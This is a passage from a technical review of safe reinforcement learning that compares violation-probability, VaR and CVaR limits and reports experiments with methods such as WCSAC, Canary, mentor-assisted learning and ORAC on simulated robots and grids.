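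They also apply the union bound to windows instead of steps to prove that the violation probability of a run is at most $\delta$ if the expected number of windows containing a violation is at most $\delta$. Longer windows don't always make this condition less wasteful. In a run of 25 steps, a single unsafe step in the middle falls in one window of length 1, five windows of length 5, thirteen windows of length 13 and one window of length 25, so medium windows are the most wasteful for isolated violations. The training method avoids this problem by adjusting the bonus according to the share of complete runs that are safe. In tests on six simulated tasks with a ball or a car, Chen and Paternain report a better balance of return and safety than either extreme gave.

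Lu and Yi handled the noise with many runs and a separate test at the end. In the problem with eight choices, their policy-gradient method trained on 168 million runs. They then drew one policy at random from those produced during training and tested it on 602,267 new runs. Its estimated violation probability was 0.1262, or 0.1279 with a margin for sampling error. This was below the limit of 0.13, so they accepted the policy.

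The final test guards against unsafe policies however training went, but it doesn't ensure a high return. The accepted policy had a return of 4.30, while the best deterministic policy has 4.40 and a numerical search found a randomised policy with 4.51. Lu and Yi's theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help.

### Experiments with joint constraints

Control engineers call a limit on the risk of a whole run a joint chance constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* compares two ways to solve such problems, using its own objective, which counts costs only in safe runs. A simulated robot had to get past obstacles and reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6. The method adds the cost so far to the state, which gives 562,500 states for 50 × 50 positions and 225 cost levels.

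Dynamic programming on this grid took 80 to 110 seconds for each risk weight. Reinforcement learning took between 91 and 132 minutes in total and gave worse results in three of four environments. In one of these, the dynamic programming policy took the robot through a narrow gap in a wall at an average cost of 14.3 per safe run, while the learned policy took the long way round at 16.3. The reward for success comes only at the end of a run, which makes learning slow. The agent therefore first learned to be as safe as possible and only then to reduce costs, which may explain its caution.

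Dynamic programming does not scale to a robot with many joints, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The grid also introduces an error. The paper proves that the true probability of staying safe can be lower than the calculated one by an amount proportional to the number of steps and the size of the cells.

Cordiano and colleagues tested their method for endless runs on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around an obstacle, with a collision limit of 10%. They knew the vehicle's dynamics and trained neural networks to estimate future costs for different risk weights. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs. A standard controller, which repeatedly planned six steps ahead against 25 randomly drawn disturbance sequences, hit it in 17%. The new method took 0.01 seconds per decision, compared with an average of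 2.94 seconds for the standard controller. More disturbance sequences would have made the standard controller safer but slower.

The new method kept the collision rate within 10% from 168 of 185 starting points. The rate was between 10% and 20% from another 11 and above 20% from the remaining six, with a maximum of 71%. Counting first violations expresses the constraint exactly, but the neural networks only approximate the values, so the vehicle can exceed its limit where those estimates are wrong.

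Cordiano and colleagues also offer a proof that their training, with exact values, leads to an optimal deterministic policy within the limit. The proof assumes that the policy's risk settles as training continues. That assumption can fail, as it did when the delivery robot kept switching between the bridge and the path while its risk weight converged. The result also can't hold for every problem, because in the two-action example the only optimal policy was to choose by coin toss.

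The average running cost was 528 with the new method and 672 with the standard controller. Part of the reduction came from runs in which the vehicle hit the obstacle. After the collision, further violation of the constraint made no difference, so the vehicle took the route with the lowest running cost, straight through the obstacle. Cordiano and colleagues regard this as the optimal behaviour after a violation. It would make sense for a building that has already become too warm, but a vehicle can't drive through a wall it has hit.

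## When is the probability of a violation the wrong quantity to limit?

A limit on the violation probability restricts how often runs violate the constraint, but not by how much. When the vehicle drove on through the obstacle after a collision, the extra damage did not raise its violation probability. This also affects the choice between actions. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes with equal returns and falls in 4% of runs on each. A fall on the first route dents its casing, at a cost of 10, and a fall on the second breaks a leg, at a cost of 100. All other runs cost nothing. With a cost limit of 5, either fall is a violation, so a rule that allows violation probabilities up to 0.05 accepts both routes.

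| | Dented casing | Broken leg |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average cost of all runs | 0.4 | 4 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 8 | 80 |

The last row is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. On the first route, these are the 4% of runs that end in a fall, each with a cost of 10, and another 1% with a cost of 0, so the CVaR is $(4\times10+1\times0)/5=8$.

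The two routes also differ in their average cost over all runs. But *SteinGate* (2026) argues that limiting the average lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. CVaR leaves out most of those safe runs.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

For a total cost $C$ and a tail probability $\delta$, the value-at-risk (VaR) is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\delta$:

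$$\text{VaR}_\delta(C)=\min\{\eta:\Pr(C>\eta)\le\delta\}.$$

Requiring $\text{VaR}_\delta(C)\le d$ is the same as requiring $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint and has the same weakness. With $\delta=0.05$, the VaR of both routes is 0, because the cost exceeds 0 in only 4% of runs. With $\delta=0.03$, the VaR is 10 for one route and 100 for the other.

CVaR adds the average excess over a level $\eta$, divided by the tail probability:

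$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(C)=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum is at $\eta=\text{VaR}_\delta(C)$. For the first route, that gives $0+0.04\times10/0.05=8$ again.

The excess is never negative, so CVaR is at least as high as VaR. If $\text{CVaR}_\delta(C)\le d$, then $\text{VaR}_\delta(C)\le d$, and the cost exceeds $d$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. A CVaR limit therefore implies the matching chance constraint, but the reverse isn't true. With $d=50$ and $\delta=0.05$, both routes satisfy the chance constraint, but the CVaR limit rules out the one where the robot breaks its leg.

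A violation probability can also make a small problem look large. In an example from *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021), an agent can move or wait at each of two steps, and each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If it moves with probability 0.9 each time, its average cost is 1.8, which meets an average limit of 1.95. But it moves twice in 81% of runs, which brings the cost to 2. Yang and colleagues use this to show how often an agent can break a limit that it meets on average. But these runs exceed the limit by only 0.05, and the worst 5% of runs also have a cost of 2. The seriousness of the 81% depends on whether a cost of 2 is much more harmful than a cost of 1.95.

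Another practical advantage of CVaR is that a designer can limit each part of a task separately and still have a limit on the whole, because the CVaR of a total cost never exceeds the sum of the parts' CVaRs. This is one of the properties that make CVaR a "coherent" risk measure, which VaR is not. Suppose the robot makes two independent deliveries by the first route. Each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level, but the VaR of their total cost is 10, because the robot falls at least once in 7.8% of such pairs. The CVaR of the total is 10.3, which is less than the sum of the separate CVaRs, 16.

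### Policy gradients with a percentile limit

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave early training methods for both kinds of limit. For a CVaR limit on the worst 5% of runs, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It carries out $N$ runs with its current policy and records their costs.
2. It adjusts $\nu$, its estimate of the VaR. The estimate goes up if more than 5% of the runs cost more than $\nu$, and down if fewer do.
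3. It adjusts the policy to lower the average cost plus a penalty on runs that cost more than $\nu$. Each of these runs counts in proportion to its excess.
4. It estimates the CVaR as $\nu$ plus the total excess divided by $0.05N$, and uses this to update the risk weight in step 3 by the Lagrangian method.

The estimate $\nu$ changes fastest and the risk weight slowest, so each quantity can nearly settle before the next one moves. With a chance constraint, the agent doesn't need $\nu$, and every run over the limit counts equally, no matter how far over it goes. Chow and colleagues proved that both versions converge, but only to a locally optimal policy, which small changes can't improve.

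In the first test, a buyer had 20 steps to accept a price. At each step the price doubled with probability 0.65 and otherwise halved, and waiting cost a little. The constraint required either that the CVaR, the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs, be at most 3, or that the cost be at most 3 in at least 95% of runs. The table shows the results for 10,000 runs of each trained policy.

| Learner | Limit on | Average cost | VaR, 5% | CVaR, 5% |
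|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Nothing | 1.18 | 4.01 | 4.46 |
| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | Violation probability | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | Nothing | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | Violation probability | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |

The last row shows the danger of limiting only the probability of a violation. That learner met its chance constraint, since its VaR of 2.30 is below 3. But the average cost of its worst 5% of runs was 4.01, higher than the 3.33 for the same learner with no limit.

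The CVaR learners were more cautious than the constraint required. The policy-gradient version raised the average cost by 70% to reach a CVaR of 2.00, although the limit was 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and suggest mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one to bring the CVaR closer to the limit.

In a second test, on choosing advertisements, a CVaR limit lowered the average number of clicks from 0.40 to 0.29 for one learner and from 0.58 to 0.25 for another. If the worst 5% of users had included any clicks, every other user would have clicked at least once, and the averages would be far higher. The published figures are therefore consistent only if the "tail" in this test covers the worst 95% of users, which makes the test weak evidence about rare outcomes.

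### WCSAC

Chow and colleagues' first method has to finish many runs before each update, and only the worst few affect its estimate of the tail. The 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues instead trains a distributional safety critic, which estimates the distribution of the future total cost after an action. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) assumes that this distribution is normal, so the critic needs only two networks, one for the mean $\mu$ and one for the variance $\sigma^2$. Both learn by step-by-step recursions. The CVaR then follows from a formula:

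$$\text{CVaR}_\delta=\mu+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta))}{\delta}\,\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\delta$. The factor in front of $\sigma$ is 0.80 for the worst half of runs and 1.75 for the worst tenth. WCSAC applies a Lagrangian weight to this estimate.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazardous area. Each step inside the area counted as 1 toward a limit of 15.

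| Limit on | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst half of runs | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst tenth of runs | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The learner with a limit on average cost stayed within it, but nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its runs, which were much worse than the unconstrained learner's. Limiting the cost of the worst tenth directly kept their average below 15, but the return fell to −0.43. Each result comes from only three training runs.

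The method's weakness is that it assumes total cost is normally distributed. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a game in which a spy goes on up to 100 missions and leaves traces on each. In one version, spies who learned too little in their first five missions had to retire, so the distribution of total cost had two peaks, one for early retirement and one for a full career. The Gaussian critic underestimated the upper tail, and the agent exceeded its CVaR limit for the worst tenth of runs.

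Their alternative critic uses quantile regression. Its network takes a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and estimates the cost that a fraction $\tau$ of runs stay below. For $\tau=0.95$, for example, training penalises an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. To estimate the CVaR of the worst tenth, the agent averages the network's outputs for random values of $\tau$ between 0.9 and 1. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution, and the agent met its limit in the spy game.

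The difference was also large on two harder robot tasks. Each method had ten training runs, and the limit was 25 on the average cost of the worst half of runs.

| Task | Critic | Average cost of the worst half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | None, no limit | 71.6 | 28.9 |
| Reaching a goal | Gaussian | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| Reaching a goal | Quantile | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| Pressing a button | None, no limit | 247.1 | 21.4 |
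| Pressing a button | Gaussian | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| Pressing a button | Quantile | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The Gaussian learner's average cost over all runs was also above 25 on both tasks, so the shape of the tail can't be the whole explanation. Its risk weight settled at a low value early in training, apparently because the critic's estimates made the policy look safe when it wasn't. The quantile learner met the limit, but it lost almost all of its return on the button task.

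Quantile critics remain in use. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) combines one with a risk weight that changes with the measured CVaR of complete runs. However, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that the earlier paper's benchmark tables give only the average cost, which is little help in judging whether the tail improved.

### Canary and Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use just the mean and variance of the cost, but without assuming a normal distribution. Their method, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. For any $x>0$,

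$$\Pr(C-\mu\ge x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}.$$

We can prove this by adding a constant $v\ge0$ to both sides of $C-\mu\ge x$ and applying Markov's inequality to the squares. The probability is then at most $(\sigma^2+v^2)/(x+v)^2$, which is smallest when $v=\sigma^2/x$.

For a cost limit $d$ above the mean, setting $x=d-\mu$ gives a bound on the violation probability:

$$\Pr(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

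The chance constraint holds if the right-hand side is at most $\delta$. Rearranging gives Canary's constraint:

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\delta-1}\;\le\;d.$$

With a 2% limit, the mean cost must lie at least $\sqrt{49}=7$ standard deviations below the cost limit. If costs were normally distributed, about two standard deviations would be enough for the chance constraint and about 2.4 for the CVaR limit.

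The factor of seven is so large because the constraint has to cover the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. Suppose the limit is 100, the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 10. The cost could be 100 in 2% of runs and about 28.6 in the rest. Exactly 2% of runs would then reach the limit, so no bound that uses only the mean and the variance can be tighter.

The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the CVaR, so a policy that satisfies Canary's constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit. For the two routes at the start, with $\delta=0.05$, the left-hand sides of the constraint are 8.9 and 89, slightly above the CVaRs of 8 and 80. The constraint therefore accounts for the severity of violations through the variance.

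But the variance also rises when some runs have unusually low costs. If half of a robot's runs have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 30, the mean and standard deviation are both 15, so the left-hand side is 120 at the 2% level. Canary would reject this policy under a limit of 100, even though its cost never exceeds 30.

Training with this constraint requires knowing how much each step adds to the mean of $C$ and the mean of $C^2$. If the cost so far is $y$ and the next step costs $c$, the square grows by $(y+c)^2-y^2=c^2+2yc$. Because this increase depends on $y$, Canary adds the cost so far to the state, and it trains a critic for each mean. Each update keeps the new policy close to the old one, as in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier method for average-cost limits. If no nearby policy satisfies the constraint, the update ignores reward and reduces the excess,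 starting with the mean cost if that alone is above the limit.

Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot the constraint. The bound grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so the bound gives no guarantee for the results below.

### Why do tail estimates become noisy?

The case for Canary depends on how much of its data the agent can use. Suppose the agent does 1,000 runs and its probability of a violation is exactly the allowed limit.

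| Quantity to estimate | Runs that contribute, 2% limit | Runs that contribute, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 20 | 1 |
| CVaR | 20 | 1 |
| Mean and variance, if every run has some cost | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 20 violations among 1,000 runs, the standard error of the violation rate is 22% of the rate itself. With a single violation, it is about 100%. Tangri and Calliess measure noise by the relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For $N$ runs it is proportional to

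$$\frac{1}{pN},\qquad\frac{1}{\delta N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{fN}$$

for the violation probability $p$, the CVaR and Canary's constraint, where $f$ is the probability that a run has any cost at all. The first two grow as the limit tightens, while the third doesn't depend on the limit. The same rates hold for the gradients that change the policy, and *BCPPO* (2026) likewise notes that CVaR gradients become noisier as the tail shrinks. In measurements on one of Canary's test environments, the noise grew for the first two estimates and stayed flat for the third.

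The advantage depends on costs being common, as they are for energy use, since every run uses some energy. Falls are rare, and if a fall costs 1, nothing else has a cost and the limit is just under 1, Canary's constraint at the 2% level reduces to a fall probability of at most about 2%. That is the original chance constraint, and only the runs with falls contribute to the estimate, so Canary has no advantage for the delivery robot on its bridge.

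The rates also assume that the costs aren't too heavy-tailed. An agent that hasn't yet seen a rare, enormous cost will underestimate the variance as well as the CVaR.

### Canary's results

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three simulated environments, each with a violation limit of 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot ran as fast as it could on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot had to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crossed a 4 × 4 grid and paid 1 for each visit to an icy tile. The comparison included four other methods:

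- PPO, a standard learner without a constraint
- CPO with a direct limit on the share of runs over the cost limit
- CPPO, which puts a Lagrangian weight on the CVaR
- CVaR-CPO, which combines CPO's updates with a distributional critic

Each method had 30 training runs per environment. The cells show the average violation rate over the second half of training, the share of runs in which that rate was at most 2%, and the average reward.

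| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100% safe, reward 81 | 1.1%, 87% safe, reward 4.0 | 1.6%, 87% safe, reward 0.67 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0% safe, reward 1,321 | 51.2%, 0% safe, reward 69.0 | 30.8%, 0% safe, reward 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0% safe, reward 203 | 6.0%, 0% safe, reward 12.1 | 4.1%, 7% safe, reward 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3% safe, reward 48 | 4.5%, 47% safe, reward 7.3 | 35.4%, 0% safe, reward 1.00 |
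| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0% safe, reward 123 | 1.5%, 87% safe, reward 6.4 | 2.0%, 53% safe, reward 0.93 |

Canary met the limit in 82 of its 90 training runs, about twice as many as CVaR-CPO, the next best method. Its violation rate also fluctuated least in every environment. In PointGoal, however, CVaR-CPO was safe just as often and had a higher average reward, though the difference in reward is close to the margin of error. A single Canary training run in PointGoal or IcyLake still had about a one in eight chance of producing a policy above the limit.

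In theory, the two CVaR methods should be safer than the chance constraint requires. They often weren't, which suggests a problem with estimation or training rather than with CVaR itself. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the results for CPPO, the only method whose settings the researchers searched. In IcyLake, all 12 settings they tried had final violation rates between 32% and 37%, and in EcoAnt, no setting brought the rate down to 2%.

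Canary gave up a lot of reward for safety. In EcoAnt it earned 6% of PPO's reward, though much of PPO's reward came from policies that exceed the limit. CPO is a fairer comparison. It earned two and a half times as much as Canary in EcoAnt, with a violation rate of 3.0%, not far above the limit. Canary's violation rate was only a tenth of the limit, so it could probably have earned some of that extra reward while staying within the limit. In IcyLake, CVaR-CPO had an average violation rate of almost exactly 2% and earned 0.93, compared with Canary's 0.67.

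A designer could try to recover some reward by giving Canary a looser limit on the probability of violation than the real one. But the designer would have to find the right limit by trial and error in each new task, because the ratio of the limit to the actual violation rate varied between tasks. It was between 2 and 4 in a separate IcyLake test with a higher cost limit, about 10 in EcoAnt, and less than 2 in PointGoal.

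Canary was safe in EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every training run there ended with its own constraint broken. The constraint requires the mean cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit, but the distance was typically 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%. The real rates were lower because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. The constraint therefore provided a wide safety margin that could absorb training errors, but it didn't prove that the policies were safe.

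The same figures show that a normal distribution can severely underestimate the violation rate. It predicts rates on the order of one in a billion in EcoAnt and one in ten million in PointGoal, but the measured rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher. A designer who trusted this estimate would have concluded that the robot could safely take far more risk. Tangri and Calliess left WCSAC itself out of their tests because, unlike their other methods, it learns from stored experience.

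### Choosing what to limit

The violation probability is the easiest quantity to understand. An inspector can check a limit such as "at most 2% of runs overload the battery" by counting violations in test runs.

The probability of a violation is also the right quantity to limit when all violations are about equally bad. If a run's loss is 1 when it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, the CVaR of the worst 5% of runs is 20 times the violation probability, for probabilities up to 5%. A CVaR limit of 0.4 is then equivalent to a violation probability limit of 2%.

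When severity varies, CVaR is the better quantity to limit, but the designer has to put all harms on one scale, deciding, for example, that a broken leg is as bad as ten dents. CVaR also allows trade-offs within the tail. For the worst 5% of runs, a disaster with severity 1,000 and probability 0.001 adds 20 to the CVaR, as much as a mishap with severity 25 and probability 0.04. A designer who finds that trade-off unacceptable can set separate chance constraints, such as at most 4% of runs with any damage and at most 0.1% with serious damage. Each limit is easy to interpret, but checking the stricter one takes far more data.

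CVaR is harder to check by testing than a violation probability, because it depends on the size of events that may not occur in the test. If one run in 2,000 has a cost of 10,000, those runs add 100 to the CVaR of the worst 5%, but only 0.0005 to the violation probability. A test of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of including none of them.

Canary's bound is easy to estimate when costs are common, but it is hard to explain and can rule out good policies. It seems more useful for training an agent than for stating the agent's requirements. The designer can train with the bound, then measure and report the finished policy's violation rate in fresh runs. This doesn't recover the reward that the agent gave up during training. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* examines when an agent can control the tail of its costs without losing reward, and notes that penalties on tail risk can make exploration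 too cautious, which some newer methods counter with deliberate optimism.

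## How much reward does caution cost?

For each limit $\delta$ on the violation probability $q(\pi)$, the highest average return $J(\pi)$ that any policy can earn is

$$R^*(\delta)=\max_{\pi:\;q(\pi)\le\delta}J(\pi).$$

The reward-risk frontier is the graph of $R^*$ against $\delta$. The delivery robot's frontier depends on whether the robot may choose its route at random.

| Limit | Best return with one fixed route | Best return with random choice |
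|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 10 |

If the agent can choose between routes at random, the frontier consists of straight lines between the routes, and lowering the risk loses more return per unit of probability as the risk gets smaller. Going from 0.10 to 0.04 reduces return by 50 units per unit of probability, and going from 0.04 to 0.01 reduces it by 100.

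A designer who can't calculate the frontier can trace it by training several agents at each of a range of thresholds or risk weights, testing the finished policies in fresh runs, and plotting their average return against their measured violation rate. The designer then drops every policy that another one beats on both measures. The violation rate has to be measured because a threshold of 0.1 on a critic's estimate may produce a rate of 0.01 or 0.2. Varying a risk weight can miss parts of the frontier if the agent can't randomise, as it missed the path when the path's return was 5.5.

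The resulting curve shows what one training method achieved, and the true frontier may be higher. The reward an agent loses to caution therefore has two parts:

$$J_{\max}-J(\pi)=\big[J_{\max}-R^*(\delta)\big]+\big[R^*(\delta)-J(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{\max}$ is the best return with no limit. Any policy that meets the limit has to bear the first part, while a better method could avoid the second. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is 0.05, but it overestimates the path's risk as 0.06 and takes the detour. It earns 4 instead of 10. Of the 6 units lost, 2.5 are unavoidable, 3 come from the poor estimate and 0.5 from not randomising.

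Loose bounds also reduce reward unnecessarily, as Canary's probably did in EcoAnt, but they can be detected from a violation rate far below the limit. Poor exploration is harder to detect, because an agent that has never found the path looks the same as one in a world without a path.

### The price implied by a threshold

By taking the path instead of the bridge, the robot gives up 3 units of return to lower its risk by 0.06. That is the right choice if avoiding a violation is worth more than $3/0.06=50$ units, on top of the reward the robot already loses when it falls. A threshold of 0.05 leads to the same choice here as a risk weight between 50 and 100. A limit on the probability of an explosion implies a rate of exchange between explosions and yield, even though Geibel and Wysotzki didn't want to count an explosion as lost yield.

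The value that a threshold implicitly places on avoiding a fall changes with the options. Suppose the robot makes a second delivery at another ravine, where the bridge's return is 16 but nothing else changes. The threshold still rules out the bridge, which now makes sense only if avoiding a fall is worth a return of at least 150. Over the two deliveries, the robot takes the path twice, for a total return of 14 and an expected 0.08 falls. If it instead took the detour at the first ravine and tossed a coin to choose between the path and the bridge at the second, it would still have an expected 0.08 falls, but its expected return would be 15.5. Using a single risk weight for both deliveries, or limiting their total risk, avoids this loss of return.

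Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether the threshold controls how much risk an agent takes, using the lava-pit environment with random noise added to the agent's movements. The agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05, but went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2, despite the noise. The difference was consistent over several trials. This comparison covers only routes, so it shows that a lower threshold made the agent more cautious, but not how much reward the agent gave up for the extra safety.

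Their cube-rotation task shows a loss of reward more directly. The robot hand practised quarter turns, and the new task required an extra eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than a learner without a safety critic but was worse at turning it. Srinivasan and colleagues call its policy overly cautious, which may be right, since the critic had learned from smaller turns. But larger turns may be more dangerous, in which case both learners could be on the frontier between reward and safety. Showing that the loss was avoidable would require finding a policy that turns the cube better without dropping it more often.

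Caution doesn't always reduce reward. On the four-legged robot, the learner without a critic had large drops in performance during training, mainly because it tried unsafe policies that ended runs early. SQRL learned faster and more steadily and finished with a higher reward.

### How caution perpetuates itself

Suppose the robot tries the path ten times and then bans any route on which it has fallen in more than 5% of crossings. The path's true risk is 0.04, so the robot has a 34% chance of falling at least once in ten crossings. If it does, it bans the path, loses 3 units of return on every later delivery, and never corrects its overestimate of the risk because it collects no more data there. An underestimate is easier to correct because the robot keeps using the route. It has a 35% chance of crossing the bridge ten times without a fall, but if it goes on using the bridge, it will soon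 fall and correct its estimate.

Training on similar actions can sometimes correct a neural network's overestimate of an action's risk. Random exploration also helps. For example, Brorholt and colleagues let their agent ignore its shield in 5% of steps. Conservative critics can make the problem worse, because they raise the estimated risk of actions that the policy is likely to choose but the agent has rarely tried.

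*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes the same problem for whole policies. If an agent can use only policies that are safe under every plausible model of its environment, the best policy may be excluded at first. Seeking reward with the permitted policies may never produce the data needed to add the best one, so the agent also has to explore to enlarge the permitted set.

Without some outside help or assumption, no method can ensure that an agent both finds high reward and avoids irreversible loss. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If the agent avoids an untried action, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries the action, it may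 never recover.

### Practising where failures are tolerable

One way around this problem is to let the robot make its first mistakes in a simulator, where they do no harm. There it can cross the path a thousand times and learn that the risk is 0.04. Srinivasan and colleagues also tune the threshold and the critic's discount factor during pre-training, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

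Practice helps only if it resembles the real task, which may be why it worked less well for the larger cube rotations. The agent can reduce this problem by continuing to train its critic online. In a test with the four-legged robot, this led to significantly higher reward on the new task, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to a less pessimistic critic.

Demonstrations can serve the same purpose. If a person has already taken the path many times, the robot can learn its risk from recordings of those trips without having to cross it first. But the robot would learn nothing about the path from recordings of a cautious person who always took the detour.

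### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding a catastrophe in each round, so small risks accumulate over many rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are recoverable, they give an algorithm whose rate of questions approaches zero over time, as does its regret, the amount by which it does worse than the mentor.

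That result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe, so an agent could achieve it by being very cautious. The 2025 paper also considers reward. Its agent starts with no knowledge of an environment where some mistakes are permanent, and it never gets a reset. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor when the current state is unlike any it has seen. This method requires a measure of similarity between states, and it requires that what the agent learns in one state apply approximately to similar ones.

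Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the mentor's, while its questions become rare. Earlier work with mentors mostly guaranteed safety alone, or compared rewards only from the state the agent had reached, which doesn't penalize a robot for having fallen into the ravine.

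The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. With states described by $n$ numbers, the regret bound after $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Cutting the bound on average regret by a factor of ten therefore takes a million times as many steps when $n=2$, and $10^{22}$ times as many when $n=10$. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may learn much faster.

If the mentor always takes the detour, a robot that copies the mentor has no regret but still earns 3 units less than it would on the path. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kosoy that can eventually do better than its mentor. It requires a finite number of states and hypotheses, and a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

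### ORAC

Optimistic exploration needs no mentor. The agent assumes that poorly understood actions will turn out well, tries them, and corrects its estimates. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) added this idea to WCSAC, the method that limits the average cost of the worst runs, to create ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic).

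ORAC trains two reward critics and between two and five cost critics on the same data, with different starting weights. Where the critics disagree, the agent probably lacks knowledge. If $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward estimates, the optimistic estimate of the return is an upper confidence bound:

$$\hat Q_R(s,a)=\mu_R(s,a)+\beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a).$$

Each cost critic estimates a set of quantiles of the total cost. For the $k$-th quantile, ORAC takes a lower confidence bound:

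$$\hat q_C^{\,k}(s,a)=\mu_C^k(s,a)-\beta_C\,\sigma_C^k(s,a).$$

It then averages these bounds over the highest quantiles to get an optimistic CVaR, $\hat Q_C$. The agent is therefore optimistic where its estimates are uncertain but still cautious about randomness in the environment.

WCSAC's ordinary policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_T$ and variance $\Sigma_T$. To explore, ORAC shifts the mean:

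$$\mu_E=\mu_T+\eta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\,g}{\lVert g\rVert_{\Sigma_T}},\qquad g=\nabla_a\big[\hat Q_R-\bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C\big]_{a=\mu_T}.$$

The gradient $g$ points towards actions with a better combination of optimistic return and optimistic cost. The size of the shift, $\eta$, starts at 4 and falls to 0 during training. The weight on cost is

$$\bar\lambda=\max\{0,\;\lambda-(d-\hat Q_C)\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lagrangian weight from training and $d$ is the cost limit. ORAC uses the shifted policy only to collect data. It trains the critics, the ordinary policy and $\lambda$ in the same way as WCSAC.

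Suppose the limit is 5 and two critics estimate the tail cost of a safe route as 5 and 9. The mean is 7, so the route looks too dangerous. With $\beta_C=2$, the lower bound is $7-2\times2=3$, which is below the limit, so the agent has a reason to try the route. If $\lambda=3$, the weight on cost falls to $3-(5-3)=1$, which shifts the agent further towards reward. But if the critics estimate the tail cost of a dangerous route as 2 and 20, the lower bound is $11-2\times9=-7$, and the agent has an even stronger reason to try the dangerous route.

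### Did optimism recover the lost reward?

The clearest test was GuardedMaze, a grid with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a cell with a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there, and the agent can't see in advance whether one is. The long route always costs 4. The average cost of the worst 5% of runs could be at most 5. The short route's average cost over all runs is within 5, but only the long route meets the limit on the worst 5%.

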